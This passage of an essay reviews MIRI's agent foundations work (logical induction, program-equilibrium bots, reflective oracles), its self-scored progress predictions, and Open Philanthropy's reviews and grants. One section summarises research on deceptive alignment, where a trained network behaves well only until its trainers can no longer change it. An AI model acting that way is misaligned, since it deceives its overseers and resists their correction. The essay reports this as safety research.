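Claims about the market's own prices look more likely to cause a paradox. One example is the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are worth $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 80 cents or more, the sentence is false and they should sell. If traders switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price then approaches 80 cents, and traders can't tell whether it is below 80 cents.

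The paper also gives an algorithm for setting the prices:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and start with the first few.
2. Give each trader a range of budgets, and cut back its orders whenever they could lose more than the budget allows.
3. Combine all these limited traders into one large trading firm, with less weight on those further down the list and those with larger budgets.
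4. Search for prices at which the firm can make almost no money in any world, and publish them as the day's probabilities.
5. The next day, add another trader to the firm and repeat.

The firm eventually includes a scaled-down copy of every trader. If any of them could exploit the market, the firm could too, and step 4 prevents that.

### What the theorem does not give

The theorem gives no useful guarantee of speed, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence and every level of confidence short of certainty, a deadline after which a logical inductor's price stays above that level. If one could, a second program could decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof and for a missed deadline at the same time. No program can decide this for a system of axioms that can describe computation. The trader in the pi example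 shows how slow the process can be, since it has to wait for the prover to work out one digit extremely far into pi before it can bet on another.

Logical inductors also come with no guarantee about their beliefs on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profits. Someone running a logical inductor would therefore not know whether its current probability for an unproved conjecture was any good.

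Logical induction is not a theory of how to act or what to think about. A user can't tell it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), because it spreads its effort over all patterns. It also doesn't settle what to believe about provably false statements, which the "logical counterfactuals" in the agenda's decision theory problem require. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A logical inductor probably has reasonable beliefs about that before the theorem is proved, but Garrabrant and colleagues had not proved this.

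They acknowledged all of this and called the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Of the 17 conditions on their list, they counted 12 as met, two as unclear and three as unmet. One of the unmet conditions requires that confidence in a universal claim approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more examples. No computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit, as theirs are, can always do that.

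"Logical Induction" compares its method to Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run either one, but Solomonoff induction resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. The paper calls it an open empirical question whether a small version of logical induction with simple traders would work well. MIRI reports that in 2017 Vanessa Kosoy applied methods from this theory to ordinary sequence prediction, with no logic involved, in "Forecasting Using Incomplete Models".

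### Programs that cooperate by proof

The agenda's leads included a 2014 result on the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Game theorists had already found a program that cooperates with itself and never loses out to a defector. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so a trivial difference ends the cooperation. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch gives the example of adding a comment to the code. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, at least in the obvious way, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

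Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because each one's choice depends on the other's. The answer, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, comes from Löb's theorem:

1. Let S be the claim "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
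2. If S has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. This is clear from FairBot's code, so the axioms prove "Prov(S) → S".
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove S.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem, which kept an agent from approving its successor, lets FairBot cooperate with a copy of itself. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

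FairBot gets 2 points against a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues improved on it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | An exact copy | The same strategy, written differently | A program that always cooperates | A program that always defects |
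|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Barasz and colleagues showed that two programs can cooperate if they can prove enough about each other's behavior, whether or not they look alike. This partly answers Soares and Fallenstein's question about what counts as a copy. The result covers only opponents whose code is visible and whose behavior is provable, so it leaves out their agenda's example of an opponent that matches the agent's choice 98 percent of the time. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a sense in which one of these programs could be optimal, but ran into several obstacles.

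Later work made the results more realistic. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, showed that programs with bounded resources can cooperate in the same way. In 2018 MIRI's researchers studied a version of the game in which programs must give up some utility to model each other. According to MIRI, Garrabrant considered this its largest public result in decision theory that year. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a proof-based FairBot also cooperates with a quite different program, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The chance of cooperating outright ensures that the simulations eventually stop.

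FairBot was still in use in late 2025. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which studies agents whose strategies take other agents' strategies as input, works through FairBot as a formal example. It repeats the proof from Löb's theorem, then argues that neither player gains by switching to another program, so the pair is a stable solution of the game. This helps explain why agents might benefit from reading each other's code, but it is a standard use of the 2014 result and doesn't extend the theory of how an agent should decide.

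### Reflective oracles

AIXI can't represent a world that contains another AIXI, because it assumes that its environment is a computable program and AIXI itself is not computable. Game theorists call a similar difficulty the grain of truth problem. For players to learn how the others behave, each must start by giving some probability to what the others actually do.

MIRI's researchers approached this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. Users ask it whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than *p*. The program may flip coins and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

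The random answers avoid a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and this is the case in which the oracle may answer at random. As with the continuous traders in logical induction, allowing answers between yes and no removes the contradiction.

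With such an oracle, researchers can define versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds containing other agents of the same kind, so an agent no longer has to be bigger than everything else in its world. Jan Leike worked with MIRI on a paper that used the idea to solve a form of the grain of truth problem. MIRI cited the paper's appearance at UAI, a leading AI conference, as indirect evidence that the research was going well.

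Reflective oracles remove only part of the separation between an agent and its world. No ordinary computer can be a reflective oracle, and an agent that has one gets its answers in a single imaginary step. The framework therefore has no natural way to represent the physical effects of thinking, so Soares's game, in which heat from the agent's computing could destroy the prizes in a box, remained a problem.

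### Trusting a successor

MIRI calls an agent design "tiling" if agents of that design will approve successors like themselves. In 2014, the Löbian obstacle made tiling difficult for agents that rely on proof. Logical induction offered a way to avoid this obstacle by replacing proof with probability.

A system can't prove, in general, that whatever its future self proves is true. But a logical inductor comes to believe something similar, that if it will later be at least 95 percent confident in a claim, then the claim is at least 95 percent likely, even if the claim seems improbable to it now. The precise theorem has to allow exceptions. Take the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below one half". If the future self gives it exactly one half, the sentence is false, so the present system should not adopt that probability.

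This is progress on the problem, but it concerns only trust in beliefs. The theorem covers a reasoner that keeps the same method and gets more time to think. An agent that builds a successor also has to trust the successor's choices, and the successor may have a different design. In 2018, MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat took a step toward this harder problem. According to MIRI, his work "solves a version of the tiling problem for logically uncertain agents".

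MIRI also tried to put some of this into software. In October 2016 its researchers were building a small simulated world inside HOL, a language for computer-checked proofs. The world contained a reasoner that had the source code of everything around it and used HOL to reason about both the world and itself. MIRI wanted to see whether all the parts could work together and what practical difficulties would arise.

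### "Embedded Agency" and learned optimization

By 2017 the list of problems had outgrown the 2014 agenda, and Garrabrant reorganized it under four headings. He and Abram Demski explained them in "Embedded Agency", which MIRI called its biggest publication of 2018 on agent foundations. It treats the four as parts of one difficulty, which is that MIRI did not know how to describe good reasoning and decision-making by an agent that is part of its environment.

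| Heading in "Embedded Agency" | Main question | Related topics in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How can an agent compare actions when it will take only one of them? | Decision theory |
| Embedded world-models | How can an agent model a world that is larger than itself and contains it? | Realistic world-models, logical uncertainty |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent hand a task to something more capable? | Vingean reflection, value specification, error tolerance |
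| Subsystem alignment | How can an agent keep its own parts from working against it? | None |

The older material changed most under robust delegation. A person building an AI system and an AI system building its successor both need to get a more capable agent to pursue the goal they had in mind. Garrabrant and Demski could therefore treat human values, correction and self-improvement as related problems.

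Subsystem alignment was new, and MIRI traces its interest in it to essays by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor. Christiano's essay was about Solomonoff induction, which considers many programs, some of which might describe worlds with intelligent inhabitants. Those inhabitants could try to influence whoever relies on the predictions. A search for good predictors could therefore find something with goals of its own.

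"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) applied this worry to machine learning. Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI research intern, led the paper and wrote it with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. Gradient descent searches for a network that scores well in training. The paper examines what happens if that network also runs a search, choosing its outputs by how well they serve an internal objective. The authors called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

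Training does not guarantee that a network's objective matches the one it was trained on. Suppose programmers train a network to find the exits of mazes, and every exit in the training mazes has a green sign above it. A network that heads for green signs does just as well in training as one that heads for exits. In a new maze with a green sign above the wrong door, it would navigate skillfully to that door. The paper calls matching the network's objective to the training objective "inner alignment", and choosing a training objective that reflects what people want "outer alignment".

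A more worrying possibility is that a network understands it is in training. If it has a different objective and wants to keep it, it has a reason to behave as its trainers want until they can no longer change it. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. Good test results would then be poor evidence that the network was safe, because an aligned network and a deceptive one could give the same answers.

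The paper made a conceptual argument and reported no experiments, so it did not show how often training produces such networks. But its vocabulary has since become standard in AI safety, and it concerns the technique developers actually use. It probably has the clearest bearing on neural networks of anything the program produced, and its topic was not on the 2014 agenda.

### Two or perhaps three of five problems

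Soares counted logical induction as "serious progress on two (maybe three)" of his five problems. He had helped write the paper, but readers can check his claim against its theorems.

Logical uncertainty is the clearest case. Soares had asked for reasoning that becomes reliable in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their method, logical induction, does so in many senses. Later results suggest that other methods may work too. To avoid certain problems, Garrabrant's group had given up on a fully Bayesian reasoner, one that starts with a single set of probabilities and updates it as evidence comes in. MIRI reports that Eisenstat later found a Bayesian solution to one of those problems. He and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also built a Bayesian version of logical induction, though MIRI called this "arguably cheating" because it gets its beliefs from an ordinary logical inductor.

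Reasoning about smarter reasoners is a sensible second choice. The self-trust theorem gives a limited reasoner grounds to rely on a later self with more time to think, which earlier proof-based methods could not do. "Serious progress" seems fair here, as long as it doesn't mean that the problem of trusting a successor was nearly solved.

The case that logical induction helped with a third problem is weaker. That problem could be learning about an environment from inside it, since the method can predict both mathematical facts and the pixels of a webcam, but Garrabrant and colleagues left that idea for later papers. It could also be decision theory. In 2016 MIRI said the framework was already giving "preliminary insights" there, because researchers could now describe agents that use logical inductors to predict the results of their own actions. In some cases those agents came to have sensible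 beliefs. But in 2018 MIRI still described its published work on how an agent could learn the right counterfactuals as incremental. Logical induction offers little help in working out what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world.

So the claim holds for two problems, though only for part of the second. In the same discussion, Soares told a questioner that logical induction "isn't that big a result" and was not a tool for aligning AI systems. It mainly raised his confidence in MIRI's method of gradually turning a vague philosophical problem into a mathematical one. He added that he would have lost confidence in the approach if MIRI had produced nothing of this caliber in five years.

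### The distance to a naturalized AIXI

His more ambitious goal for 2020 was a complete theory of an ideal agent inside its world. MIRI's published work did not come close. Some of the parts existed, but they did not fit together into an agent.

| What a naturalized AIXI needed | What MIRI had published by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning with limited time | Logical induction, with guarantees only in the long run |
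| A model of a world that contains the agent | Reflective oracles, which allow for other agents of equal power but not for the physical effects of thinking |
| A way to choose actions | Solutions for special cases such as FairBot, and no general theory of logical counterfactuals |
| Goals that refer to things in the world | Statements of the problem, and no general solution |
| Trust in successors | Self-trust for logical inductors, and a solution to one version of the tiling problem |

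A gap in any row leaves the agent undefined, and MIRI did not claim to have filled every row. "Embedded Agency" is largely a list of things its authors did not understand, and MIRI described its public results from 2018 as "interesting (though not groundbreaking)". MIRI also kept more of that year's research private than Garrabrant had expected, so its researchers may have known more than the published papers show. In December 2020, MIRI highlighted new theoretical work that returned to basic questions. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames addressed where an agent ends and its world begins, and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addressed how to learn in a world too complicated to model exactly.

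## MIRI's yearly scores for its own progress

For each year from 2015 to 2018, MIRI rated its public research area by area and compared the ratings with predictions. Soares made the predictions for the first three years, and he and Garrabrant judged the outcomes. Garrabrant did both for 2018. The scale runs from 1 to 5: "limited" progress, "weak-to-modest", "modest", "modest-to-strong" and "sizable". MIRI used only the words at first and added the numbers in April 2017.

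### What the numbers measure

A score depends on the largest technical result in a category. In MIRI's example, a year with one modest result in decision theory and a following year with ten would both score 3. Likewise, three "limited" results don't add up to a "modest" one. According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the ratings include results not yet written up but leave out work that MIRI does not expect to publish soon.

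Adding these scores up makes no sense. They rank results by importance, but nobody at MIRI said how far apart the steps are, so a 4 can't be treated as two 2s. A total could also count one result twice. In 2016, logical induction was the main reason for both MIRI's 5 in logical uncertainty and its 4 in Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a smarter successor.

The scale also has a top score of 5, so it can't distinguish between advances that reach it. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) calls logical induction the institute's largest advance so far on logical uncertainty "by a significant margin". Logical induction received a 5, the same score as the previous year's work, in which MIRI's researchers had split the problem into two parts and solved each separately.

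The predictions are harder to interpret than the scores, because Soares combined the chance of an important result with its likely size. In 2017, he predicted a 2 for learning about the world from inside it, because he thought small steps were probable and a large insight unlikely. The predictions also reflected how much work MIRI planned to do. Value specification, the problem of giving a machine worthwhile goals, was a low priority in 2015. Soares's forecast of limited progress was correct, mostly because MIRI had planned little work on the problem.

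### Predictions and outcomes

In each cell, the first number is the prediction and the second is MIRI's score for the outcome. MIRI replaced four of its five original categories in 2018.

| Category | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | |
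| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Embedded world-models | | | | 3 → 1 |
| Robust delegation | | | | 2 → 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | | | | 2 → 2 |
| Other | | | | 2 → 2 |

From 2015 to 2017, MIRI's progress matched the prediction in eight of 15 cases, exceeded it in four and fell short in three. All three shortfalls were in error tolerance (correcting a machine) and value specification (giving it the right goal). In 2018, MIRI did worse than predicted in three of five categories and better in none.

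In *2015 in review*, Bourgon (2016) explained the first shortfall in error tolerance. MIRI had put some effort into corrigibility as a mid-level priority, but found only small improvements. He suggested that the problem might be less tractable than MIRI had thought, or that it might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty. MIRI planned to do more in both weak categories in 2016, and Soares predicted a 3 for each. These categories were the main subjects of MIRI's new machine learning agenda. Afterwards, MIRI said that the work was still at a very early stage and that its researchers had spent too much of the year writing papers and proposals.

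Soares then lowered both predictions to 1 for 2017. Error tolerance scored 2 that year, which was higher than he had predicted for 2017 but lower than he had predicted for either 2015 or 2016.

Soares's largest prediction errors were in Vingean reflection. MIRI had seen no major theoretical advance there since late 2012, and Soares thought researchers needed other tools first, so he predicted a 1 for 2016. Logical induction turned out to be such a tool, and the score was 4. He predicted another 1 for 2017, and the score was 4 again. Errors this large at least suggest that nobody at MIRI later adjusted the predictions to make them look good.

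### When MIRI made the predictions

MIRI first published its expectations for 2015 in July 2016, almost seven months after the year had ended. Soares published his 2016 predictions that August in a MIRI strategy post, and described them as personal predictions he had made earlier in the year. By then the researchers already had logical induction, and in the same post Soares promised to announce "a sizable new logical uncertainty result" once they had written it up.

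Garrabrant writes in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he had the central idea while walking to work in February 2016. He and Taylor proved the main result the same day, and the next six months went mostly into making the theory cleaner. Soares did not date his prediction of "sizable" progress, so he may have written it down before or after that walk. The 5 → 5 for logical uncertainty in 2016 is therefore weak evidence that MIRI could foresee its own results.

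Soares promised to publish his predictions early each year, starting in 2017. He recorded his 2017 predictions on March 21, and MIRI published them at the end of April. Garrabrant's predictions for February to December 2018 appeared on March 31 of that year. Of these ten predictions, five matched the outcome, two were too low and three were too high.

### How the weakest categories disappeared

When Garrabrant reorganized the agenda, he put most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification into one category, robust delegation. Since only the largest result in a category counts, a merged category gets the highest score of any of its parts. MIRI did not spell out this rule for merging, but all its converted figures fit it:

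| Year | Predictions for the three old categories | Prediction for robust delegation | Scores for the three old categories | Score for robust delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 2016 | 1, 3, 3 | 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 4 |
| 2017 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 4 |

In 2016, Soares had been much too pessimistic about one of these subjects and too optimistic about the other two. With the three merged into one, he appears to have been slightly too pessimistic. Over the three years, progress fell short of three of the 15 predictions under the original categories and none of the nine under the new ones.

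MIRI pointed this out itself in March 2018, warning that its 2016 predictions "look more accurate in the above breakdown than they actually were". It said that they should count as several failures and printed the figures for the old categories as well. But in its later review of 2017, MIRI gave only the new categories and did not repeat the warning. Someone who read only that review would see a 4 for robust delegation in both 2016 and 2017, but would not learn that error tolerance and value specification had never scored above 2.

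Because of the merger, MIRI stopped reporting separately on corrigibility. Robust delegation scored 1 in 2018, so none of the public results it covered that year, including any on corrigibility, can have ranked higher.

The new "other" category has a different problem. MIRI had said it would probably use this category for progress on the machine learning agenda. Garrabrant predicted a score of 2 and later gave it a 2. However, the main publications MIRI listed there were "Embedded Agency", which introduces the whole subject, and a set of exercises for newcomers. Both may have been useful, but neither was progress on the machine learning agenda, and it is hard to see how a rule based on the largest technical result applies to them.

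### Two sets of predictions for 2016

MIRI's posts appear inconsistent about what Soares predicted for 2016. The April 2017 strategy post lists predictions of 5 for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction and 1 for Vingean reflection. The review of 2017 lists 3 for embedded world-models and 3 for robust delegation, the categories that later covered those subjects.

According to the August 2016 post, Soares originally predicted "sizable" progress in logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, "limited" progress in Vingean reflection and "modest" progress in the other three categories. On the later scale, these are a 5, a 1 and three 3s. MIRI's review of 2016 lists the same predictions.

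The merger explains the 3 for robust delegation, which combines a prediction of 1 with two predictions of 3, but the 3 for embedded world-models is almost certainly a mistake. That category is mainly a new name for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, so the prediction should still be 5, as it was when MIRI first converted the figures in March 2018. Someone may have copied the 3 from the line above, where the 2015 entry correctly shows a score of 5 against a prediction of 3. The error makes MIRI seem to have far exceeded its expectations for 2016 in this category, when it had only met them.

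### The end of the predictions

In its review of 2018, MIRI said it would not register predictions for 2019 because it was too hard to predict what it would disclose. Since the ratings covered only public work, anyone predicting them had to guess both what the researchers would find and how much of it MIRI would release. Garrabrant had already guessed wrong about how much would be released in 2018.

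This makes the three shortfalls of 2018 difficult to interpret. The researchers may have met Garrabrant's predictions in private, since unpublished results could only have raised the scores, or they may have found little. MIRI cautioned that the scores did not represent its view of its overall progress and were not meant as "a good proxy for that question".

Garrabrant was strict about at least one of the 2018 scores. He thought Eisenstat's "untrollable prior", the Bayesian solution to one of the problems behind logical induction, deserved a 2. It appeared in 2018, but Garrabrant counted it for 2017 because Eisenstat had found it that year. As a result, embedded world-models scored 1 instead of 2 for 2018, while its 2017 score, which was already 2, stayed the same.

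MIRI could have kept predicting its total progress, public and private, and published only the numbers, since a 2 for decision theory reveals almost nothing about the research behind it. Outsiders could not have checked such scores against papers, but they could have seen whether MIRI was meeting its own expectations, including for the undisclosed directions, which never had a public score. Instead, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports "limited progress" on those directions without a score. For the public work, MIRI asked several researchers to choose and comment on their own highlights. Demski, for instance, called one of his arguments "a large-ish decision theory result".

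MIRI raised about $601,000 in its 2019 fundraiser, well short of its $1 million goal. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that several donors disagreed with MIRI's secrecy or felt they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give. It also mentions other possible causes, including low cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law. MIRI did not know how much each had mattered.

### The limits of self-scoring

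Open Philanthropy's later study of its own forecasts, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022), describes a stricter system. Staff who recommend a grant can write down specific predictions, each with a deadline and a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that a group will have staff in at least two more European countries by January 1, 2018. When the deadline comes, they mark each prediction true or false. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them, enough for Open Philanthropy to check whether events its staff called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. Predictions made with more than 90 percent confidence had come true only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of these.

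MIRI made 20 predictions in four years without probabilities, so nobody can test its confidence in this way. Basic research is harder to predict than hiring, and a list of theorems to prove by a certain date might have pushed researchers toward easy ones. But MIRI could have named a few specific results for each category and given each result a probability.

Open Philanthropy saw a risk of bias even in its own system, because the same person usually writes a prediction and later scores it. Prieto warns that people may unintentionally choose events that are easy to predict or decide doubtful cases in their own favor. MIRI had more room for the second bias, since there is no agreed test for whether a theorem is "modest" or "sizable". Soares also co-wrote the paper on logical induction, and Garrabrant was the main inventor of logical induction.

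The low scores are more convincing because Soares and Garrabrant had little to gain from giving error tolerance a 1 two years in a row, or from reporting three shortfalls in 2018. Their scores are good evidence that MIRI thought it had made much more progress in the theory of reasoning than in how to correct a machine or give it good goals.

The scores are much weaker evidence about how close MIRI was to solving anything. Decision theory scored 3 in each of the first three years, as predicted, yet MIRI still had no general theory of logical counterfactuals after the third. A 5 means that a result was large by MIRI's standards, and others could disagree. In a question-and-answer session in October 2016, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by a set of preliminary results leading to logical induction. Three months earlier, MIRI had rated its 2015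 progress on the same problem "sizable".

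## How outside reviewers judged agent foundations, and MIRI's reply

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to judge MIRI's agent foundations research to help it decide how much money to give the institute. The reviewers found most of the research unimpressive and doubted that it would do much to make advanced AI safer, so Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a third of the yearly sum it had considered. About a year later the funder made a much larger grant, although it was still skeptical of the research.

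### How the review worked

At its request, Open Philanthropy received five results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy from the previous 18 months:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, describes software that lets HOL, the language for computer-checked proofs, reason about its own proofs.
- "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical relations between them.
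- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gives a way to predict the results of long computations from patterns in earlier ones.
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Kosoy, also deals with logical uncertainty.
- The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its four technical advisers, might have helped write. The other advisers were the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers reviewed each of the first four papers, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100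 hours studying the agenda and talked many times with MIRI's staff. The advisers and the grantmakers then met for a day to compare impressions.

The external academic reviewers did not assess logical induction, which became the program's best-known result, because there was no paper to send them and MIRI wanted the result kept confidential at that stage. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

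### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy published reviews of three papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The HOL paper did best. Its software lets a program check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on, to a depth that depends on how strong an assumption one makes about very large sets. The external reviewer called this "an important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. But nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself. One of the advisers thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected future agents to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

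"Inductive Coherence" interested its reviewers less. One academic pointed out that someone who had to decide quickly could not tell whether the method's early probabilities were close to its final ones. The running time also grows double-exponentially, roughly like 2^(2^*n*), which is about 4 billion steps for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6.

An adviser questioned whether the paper was about safety. It guarantees that a reasoner will eventually detect certain patterns, which makes the reasoner stronger but not necessarily safer. A system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it accounts for its uncertainty, while one that meets the paper's standard can still assign certainty to something false, provided that it would correct the mistake given more time. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward. Researchers had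 found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good its options are, and they developed a version that fixed the problem and performed better.

The paper on delayed predictions fared worst. One academic found gaps in the main proof, which they suspected the authors could fix, and thought an expert could reproduce the result in a couple of weeks. The same reviewer found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a problem that exists only because computing power is limited. Another wrote that a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

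Open Philanthropy asked how long other people would need if they were "working on these questions", so these time estimates measure how hard the results were to get once someone had posed the problem. They don't measure the work of posing the problems, which MIRI thought was much of its contribution.

### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It was much less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable. According to its summary, the advisers thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce comparable output in one to three years, and that a supervised student would be substantially faster.

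That unfavorable comparison can't show what MIRI got for the whole $1.65 million it spent in 2015, because the sample favored newer staff and left out some of MIRI's stronger papers.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. This was the largest grant MIRI had ever received, according to MIRI's announcement (2016). A grant meant to let MIRI grow as fast as possible would have been about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers.

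Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI money mostly for reasons unrelated to the five papers. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail, hoped that the new machine learning agenda would go better, and wanted more people with different approaches in a small field. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also took seriously the chance that it was wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

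### What Soares had predicted

Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI what it expected them to say. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published the probabilities he had sent. For the external reviewers they were:

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | 65% | 25% | Strong praise from the one external reviewer |
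| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Little enthusiasm from either reviewer |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two critical reviews |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |

He correctly predicted that most of the work would not impress academics, and he foresaw some of their complaints in detail, such as the charge that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored standard simplifications. But he wrongly expected most readers not to understand the HOL paper. He had said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. When a reviewer found gaps in the proof, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor supplied clarifications.

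Soares agreed with much of the criticism, and he also did not find "Inductive Coherence" or "Asymptotic Convergence" compelling on its own. He was interested in how the two obvious methods, one for respecting logic and one for learning patterns, did not fit together. Trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction.

He was more hopeful about the advisers, who were also supposed to judge progress by MIRI's own standards. He gave a 45 percent chance that they would call "Inductive Coherence" good progress by those standards, and 50 percent for the HOL paper. He gave only 20 and 15 percent chances, respectively, that they would judge the papers useful against AI risk. So he did not expect the whole exercise to be uninformative, and the advisers' cool response to "Inductive Coherence" should count as some evidence against the paper.

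### Whether outsiders could check the work

Open Philanthropy summarized MIRI's position more strongly. It said MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

If that is true, a bad review is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that MIRI has or has not made substantial progress. Suppose also that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time if it had, and 95 percent of the time if it had not. The chance of progress after an unimpressed review is then:

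(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46 percent

The outsider has learned hardly anything, because a group doing poor work could make the same prediction, get the same reviews and claim that they proved nothing. In comments that Soares included with his own, Yudkowsky said he expected any technique people could really use in a safe AI to have a very simple core, so that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". On this view, an outsider can't use technical difficulty as a measure of progress either.

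In MIRI's defense, Soares wrote that choosing which problem to work on depends on mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind such intuition is very hard to convey. That may explain why a professor with one paper and no background was not persuaded. It explains less well why Dewey remained unconvinced after 100 hours and with direct access to the staff. Soares suggested that MIRI's choices would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving its problems or failing to, which is a fair but slow test.

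Under this prediction, a single enthusiastic review would still be evidence that MIRI had made progress. With the same numbers, reviewers would be impressed 20 percent of the time if it had and 5 percent of the time if it had not, so the review would raise the chance of progress from 50 to 80 percent.

### The $3.75 million grant

In 2017, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. That October, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the yearly sum it had decided against in 2016. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI called the grant by far the largest contribution in its history.

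Open Philanthropy's other reason concerned how a large grant would look, not MIRI's results. In 2016 it had made few grants on AI risk, so a large one might have looked like a strong endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several more, so it worried less about this.

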